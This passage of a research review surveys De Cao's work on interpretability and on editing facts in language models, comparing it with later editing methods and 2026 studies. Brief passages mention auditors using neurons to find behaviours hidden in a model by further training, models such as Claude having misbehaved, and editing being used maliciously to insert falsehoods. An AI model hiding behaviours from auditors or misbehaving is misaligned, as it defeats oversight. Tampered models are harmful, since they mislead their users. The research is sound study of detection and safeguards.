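Entity-GCN's original ablation suggested that coreference edges barely help. GraphMask, however, kept some of them in the bottom layer, and only 2.3% of those duplicated a matching-name edge, compared with 32.4% of coreference edges in the whole dataset. Entity-GCN thus used coreference mainly where name matching failed. The two findings are compatible, since edges that help in a few hard cases may add little to average accuracy. The ablation also used ELMo vectors, while the GraphMask analysis used GloVe.

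GraphMask also suggests that Entity-GCN gathers evidence about many candidate answers, including wrong ones, rather than only following a chain of facts to its prediction. The retained edges connected the question's subject to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate almost as often, in 69.2%.

In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), De Cao, Schmid and colleagues used masks to change a model's predictions instead of preserving them. They studied an LSTM, an older type of language model that processes text word by word, with 1,300 hidden units, or neurons. Their method looks for a few units to change, and the values to give them, to flip a particular choice. They tested it on switching verbs between singular and plural and on changing the pronoun for a person known only by profession, such as an economist. A penalty discouraged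 changes to the model's other predictions.

Changing the units once, at the subject of the sentence, flipped 88.8% of the verbs using five units and 95.8% of the pronouns using an average of 5.7. Changing them at every word raised these rates to 99.3% and 100%, using an average of 3.3 units. On five newly trained copies of the model, the method flipped 88.7% of the verbs using an average of 4.7 units. It took half an hour, while REINFORCE, a standard way to train through random choices, took 3.6 hours. REINFORCE also reached lower accuracy and used more units.

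For verbs, the search found two units that earlier researchers had identified by testing neurons one at a time. This is causal evidence, since changing the units changes the choice, but it doesn't show that the information is stored only there. De Cao and colleagues suspected that the units start a memory that other parts of the network then hold. The set of units also varied between runs. In 25 runs with changes at every word, three units appeared every time and three others appeared in 32% to 56% of runs.

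### Should researchers build interpretable models instead?

Despite these results, De Cao ends the thesis by advising researchers to move away from post-hoc methods. De Cao argues that because nobody can fully know what a deep neural network does, nobody can fully demonstrate that a post-hoc explanation is faithful. De Cao therefore recommends models that are interpretable by design and expects them to be much more robust. De Cao calls this advice "opinionated" and similarly prefers models built to be editable.

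In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes the premise, which many researchers had come to accept, that a network's neurons mix unrelated concepts and so can't be studied without first training a second model to separate them. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

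More detailed studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or a random one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

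Readable neurons are still far from fully explaining a decision. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so larger models leave more to explain in each prediction. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood, and Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. De Cao's premise therefore still holds today, but the 2026 findings weaken any claim that full knowledge is impossible.

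Incomplete knowledge of a network does leave an explanation's faithfulness unproven, but this argument depends on the word "fully". Researchers can usefully test an explanation without a complete account of the network, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues did with GraphMask's by removing whole layers. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions to simulate how strongly neurons fire, and the simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the real activity. De Cao accepts that approximate tests exist but doubts how accurate or safe they are. That doubt is a reason for caution and better tests, but it doesn't make post-hoc explanations worthless.

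The final recommendation also depends on an assumption De Cao doesn't defend, that models built to be interpretable escape the same problem. He describes one kind, which Bastings, Aziz and Titov trained in 2019 with gates much like DiffMask's. The model selects a few words, under a constraint on how many, and bases its prediction only on those, so it is certain which words the prediction used. But neural networks still make the selection and the prediction, and their inner workings need explaining too.

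Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1, an early image model, are the best support for the advice in this recent work. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to its architecture, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Design clearly affects how readable a network is. But engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, so the result also suggests that ordinary progress can make models more readable without a separate effort.

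Practical results give reason to continue post-hoc work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the neurons of ordinary models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards work more immediately useful for safety. One reason is the need to investigate why existing models, including Claude, have misbehaved. Designing future models to be more readable would not explain that misbehaviour.

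## Editing facts stored in a language model

A language model can learn facts that are wrong or that later go out of date. *Knowledge editing* means changing a trained model's answer about a chosen fact without changing its other answers. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defined the task, proposed four measures for it and presented KnowledgeEditor, a network that learns to make such changes. KnowledgeEditor changes the model's weights, so its effects last, unlike those of De Cao's interventions on neurons, which altered a network's activity while it ran.

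### The task and its measures

Suppose a model with parameters *θ* answers *y* to the input *x*, and someone wants it to answer *a* instead. The editor must find new parameters *θ*′ that make the model answer *a* to *x* and to any rewording of *x*, without changing its other answers.

In the paper's example, a BART model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and Windhoek was not among its five best guesses. After the edit, Windhoek came first, even for "How is Namibia's capital city called?", a wording the editor had not received. Moscow remained the top answer for the capital of Russia, and its score changed only from −0.55 to −0.56.

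There are other ways to correct a model. Retraining it on corrected data takes a great deal of computation. Fine-tuning it on the one fact takes little, but ordinary fine-tuning does not prevent the model's other answers from changing. Retrieval supplies a document containing the right fact when a question arrives, but the wrong fact remains in the weights.

Two groups had worked on editing in 2020, and De Cao, Aziz and Titov credit both. Sinitsin and colleagues trained a model so that a few gradient steps would later be enough to correct it. That is impractical for a large language model that someone has already trained. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model while limiting how far its weights could move. De Cao, Aziz and Titov objected that neither method ensured that other answers would survive or that paraphrases would get the same new answer. Their four measures test for both:

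- *Success rate* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer.
- *Retain accuracy* is the share of other inputs that get the same answer as before, right or wrong.
- *Equivalence accuracy* is the share of paraphrases that get the new answer.
- *Performance deterioration* is the proportion of the model's original performance that the edit destroys.

Retain accuracy can reveal damage that performance deterioration does not. The BART model in the tests answered only 22.1% of questions correctly, so an edit could change many of its wrong answers without lowering its accuracy. De Cao, Aziz and Titov wanted to preserve even the wrong answers, because a company may have tested a model's behaviour extensively before releasing it.

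### How KnowledgeEditor works

KnowledgeEditor is a *hyper-network*, a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network or changes to them. It first reads the question, the old answer and the new answer with an LSTM and condenses them into a single vector. From this vector, five small networks compute the change to each weight matrix *W* of the language model:

Δ*W* = σ(*η*) · (*A* ⊙ ∇*L* + *B*), with *A* = softmax(*α*) ⊗ *γ* and *B* = softmax(*β*) ⊗ *δ*.

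Here ∇*L* is the gradient that fine-tuning would use, which measures how each number in *W* affects the model's error on the new answer. The small networks produce the vectors *α*, *β*, *γ* and *δ* and the number *η*. The softmax function turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1, and ⊗ multiplies every element of one vector by every element of another to produce a matrix. *A* rescales the gradient element by element, and *B* adds a shift. σ(*η*) lies between 0 and 1, and when it is close to 0 the matrix *W* stays almost unchanged.

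This design reduces how many numbers the editor has to predict. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but the editor predicts only four vectors of 768 numbers and one more number, a total of 3,073, which is about 192 times fewer. The editor is still large, with 67 million parameters in the version for BART, about half as many as BART itself.

The gradient is an important input. Without it, the fact-checking editor took about ten times as long to train, and the question-answering editor never learned the task properly. But the final updates pointed in directions almost unrelated to the gradient's. De Cao suggests that the editor may turn the gradient towards changes that do less damage, but adds that the similarity scores may be close to zero because there are so many parameters.

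Training looks for the editor's parameters *φ* that make the new answer most likely, within a limit on side effects:

minimise Σ *L*(*θ*′; *x̂*, *a*), subject to *C*(*θ*, *θ*′) ≤ *m*.

The sum runs over the question and its paraphrases *x̂*, and *C* measures how much the model's output probabilities for other inputs have changed. As with DiffMask, the team turned the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. Whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of edits, they reduced the tolerance *m* by a fifth.

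De Cao, Aziz and Titov limited changes to the model's outputs rather than to its weights, as Zhu and colleagues had done, because a tiny change to a neural network's weights can alter many answers. To test this choice, they trained the same editor with a limit on weight changes instead. On question answering, 99.10% of this version's edits succeeded, but it retained only 46.66% of other answers.

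### Results on single edits

The team tested the editor on two models that answered without access to documents. One was a BERT model that classified claims as true or false, and each edit reversed one of its classifications. The other was the BART question-answering model, and each edit replaced one of its answers with an answer it had ranked lower. The team produced paraphrases by translating the inputs into German and back.

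| Method | Facts: success (%) | Facts: retained (%) | Facts: paraphrases (%) | Questions: success (%) | Questions: retained (%) | Questions: paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100.0 | 99.44 | 42.24 | 98.68 | 91.43 | 89.86 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 86.95 | 95.58 | 100.0 | 67.55 | 97.77 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all layers | 100.0 | 94.07 | 83.30 | 80.65 | 95.56 | 76.41 |
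| KnowledgeEditor | 98.80 | 98.14 | 82.69 | 94.65 | 98.73 | 86.50 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on paraphrases | 98.50 | 98.55 | 95.25 | 94.12 | 98.56 | 91.20 |

Fine-tuning all layers always produced the new answer, but on question answering it also changed almost a third of the other answers. Fine-tuning only the first layer changed fewer of them, but in fact-checking the edit often failed to carry over to paraphrases. KnowledgeEditor succeeded slightly less often but left far more of the other answers unchanged. It made only one update per edit, while the other methods repeated theirs until they succeeded or reached a limit. With repeated updates and training on paraphrases, its success rate on question answering rose to 99.55%, with 97.68% of other answers unchanged.

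In fact-checking, training on paraphrases raised equivalence accuracy from 82.69% to 95.25%, a gain of 12.56 percentage points. De Cao and colleagues write that accuracy improved by more than 70%, but that figure is correct only for the reduction in errors, which fell from 17.31% to 4.75%.

These are strong results for one edit, but every test started again from the original model. In his thesis, De Cao names this as a main limitation of the study, since real applications need many successive updates. Even with the basic editor's 98.73% retention, a single edit changed 1.27% of the other answers. If each further edit changed a random 1.27%, about 55 edits would change half of them at least once.

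### MEND and SERAC

Mitchell and colleagues addressed two of KnowledgeEditor's limits in 2022. Their first method, MEND, also uses small editing networks, but only to transform the fine-tuning gradient. For a single example, the gradient of a layer is the product of two vectors, so MEND can work on the vectors instead of the full matrix. This made it practical for much larger models, including one with 11 billion parameters. According to De Cao, it performed at least as well as KnowledgeEditor. MEND can also make several edits at once, but it did this well only for up to about five.

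Their second method, SERAC, stores edits in an external memory and learns when they should override the original model. In a test with 75 simultaneous edits, SERAC was almost perfectly accurate, while KnowledgeEditor, MEND and the method of Sinitsin and colleagues failed completely.

### Where does a model store a fact?

De Cao, Aziz and Titov also examined which weights their editor changed, since these might show where BART stores facts. The editor made its largest changes to the attention weights that determine which tokens exchange information, especially in the bottom layer. The weights that determine what information passes between tokens changed less. The team found this surprising and left a proper investigation to others.

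Meng and colleagues reached a different answer with two editors, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023). They used *causal tracing*, which adds noise to the name of a fact's subject until the model loses the fact, then restores internal states one by one to find those that bring it back. This pointed to the network's middle feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. ROME edits one such layer, and MEMIT spreads many edits over several.

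Both findings can be right, because a change to attention could bypass a stored fact without altering the part of the model that stores it. The models also differ, since BART has separate parts for processing input and generating output, and the GPT models that Meng and colleagues studied do not.

More recent work questions whether the location of a fact is a good guide to editing it. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) compares layers chosen by their gradients with layers chosen by causal analysis. Over ten successive edits in three models, the gradient method scored 7.9% higher on average. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a hyper-network editor that chooses layers separately for each fact. Compared with choosing layers at random, this made little difference to inserting new facts but did more to protect others. After 8,000 edits, the model scored 82.10% on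 the new facts, compared with 81.00% for random layers, and 48.42% on unrelated questions, compared with 30.32%. The random layers came from a range the team had already selected, so the small difference on new facts doesn't mean that any layer would do.

### Thousands of successive edits

A hyper-network such as KnowledgeEditor learns to change one particular set of weights, and its training no longer fits once many edits have altered them. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason why earlier hyper-networks struggled beyond about 100 edits, and introduces RLEdit, which trains the hyper-network on long sequences of edits. According to *UltraEdit* (2025), this training rewards the hyper-network for inserting the new fact, preserving unrelated answers and earlier edits, and keeping its changes small.

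Wang and colleagues built HiEdit on RLEdit, adding a second hyper-network that selects about half of the available layers for each edit. They made 8,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They compared HiEdit with methods including AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that tries to confine changes to directions that don't affect existing knowledge.

| Editor | New answers (%) | Unrelated questions (%) | Earliest edits (%) |
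|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.58 | 38.64 | 38.26 |
| MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 3.29 | 0.66 | 2.67 |
| AlphaEdit | 16.22 | 3.87 | 9.10 |
| RLEdit | 81.43 | 42.73 | 70.72 |
| HiEdit | 82.10 | 48.42 | 75.16 |

The hyper-network approach has thus improved greatly since the test with 75 edits. But HiEdit raised the score on the unrelated questions by almost ten points, so many of those answers must have changed, even if often for the better. De Cao's standard, retain accuracy, would count each of these changes as a failure. The results also depend on the test. On CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert, HiEdit scored only 31.66% and RLEdit 27.93% when Wang and colleagues used a strict measure.

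### Editing in realistic use

High scores can also come from lenient testing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers given by Llama-2-7b-chat. Success averaged 38.5%, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 61.1%, while ROME reached 58.5% and MEND 33.3%.

One cause was *teacher forcing*, in which the test software supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer while the model predicts the next one, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. Many tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over, which such a test would count as correct. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's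 score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. De Cao's success rate, as defined in 2021, uses the model's own top-ranked answer, so it avoids the problem of teacher forcing.

After 1,000 successive edits, average success fell to about 10%, and MEND scored zero. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also reports that earlier methods deteriorated significantly over 4,000 edits. These recent comparisons don't include KnowledgeEditor, and the most similar method they test is MEND.

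Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose an explanation for the damage. A model's hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit moves them by *c*ₖ in direction *k*, the relative change is

*R*ₖ = √*n* |*c*ₖ| / *σ*ₖ,

where *σ*ₖ/√*n* is the usual variation in that direction over *n* inputs. Where *σ*ₖ is tiny, even a small edit overwhelms the normal signal. Greater distortion went with less reliable edits for ROME and MEMIT, but there was no significant link for AlphaEdit, and Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis. It fits De Cao's finding that a limit on weight changes fails to protect a model's outputs.

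A model may also repeat a new answer without using it consistently. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,000 facts into a version of Llama-3-8B. With RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer to 72.5% of the questions but picked it in only 41.9% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 33.7% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit scored 78.0% and 79.4% on the same two measures, but it increasingly damaged the model's general abilities. In *ScEdit*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that every method they tested did worse on questions about how to do something than on questions asking for a fact.

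### Correcting errors and inserting falsehoods

De Cao and colleagues argue that editing doesn't worsen the potential harms of language models and can reduce them, because people can correct a model once they discover a problem. They also warn that malicious users could insert falsehoods.

Their own experiment supports the warning. The fact-checking model classified 77.1% of claims correctly. Each edit reversed a verdict, so roughly three-quarters of the edits must have replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, and the editor cannot distinguish these from corrections.

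Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in a model, then overwrote them with false answers. With AlphaEdit, the model then picked the false answer in 56.6% of multiple-choice tests, compared with about 8% with RLEdit and UltraEdit. Restoring the true answers with AlphaEdit didn't fully undo the harm, since the model picked them only 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the first round of edits.

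Current editing methods may suit an attacker better than a maintainer, because an attacker may need only one falsehood to hold, while a maintainer needs thousands of corrections to last. When Yang and colleagues tested ROME on Llama-2-7b-chat, its success rate fell from 58.5% for single edits to 0.1% after 1,000. Editing makes tampering easier and more precise, but anyone who can edit a model's weights could already tamper with it by fine-tuning.

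### Models with external memory

De Cao recommends building models to be editable instead of trying to edit arbitrary ones, and makes a similar recommendation for interpretability. De Cao gives the example of a language model with an external memory that people can control, which should be much easier to update.

Recent evidence strongly favours external memory. Ren and colleagues compared weight editing with SCR, a retrieval method that stores new facts as text and gives the model the relevant ones with each question. After successive edits to a reasoning model, the model gave the new answer 90% of the time with SCR, 46% with AlphaEdit and never with MEND. SCR also left the score on unrelated questions unchanged. In multiple-choice tests by Gu and colleagues, the unedited model picked the new answer 88.5% of the time when given a supporting passage, more often than any edited model did without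 one.

An external memory is useful only if the system finds the right entry. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights and matches them to a model's hidden states, succeeded on 1.2% of the questions in the single-edit test by Yang and colleagues. Retrieval also makes each answer slower. SCR was right on 45% of questions that required the reasoning model to draw a conclusion from a new fact.

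SCR and SERAC both add an external memory to an ordinary, already trained model. De Cao was therefore right to expect such memory to make updates easier, but the results don't show that developers need to design a language model for editing from the start.
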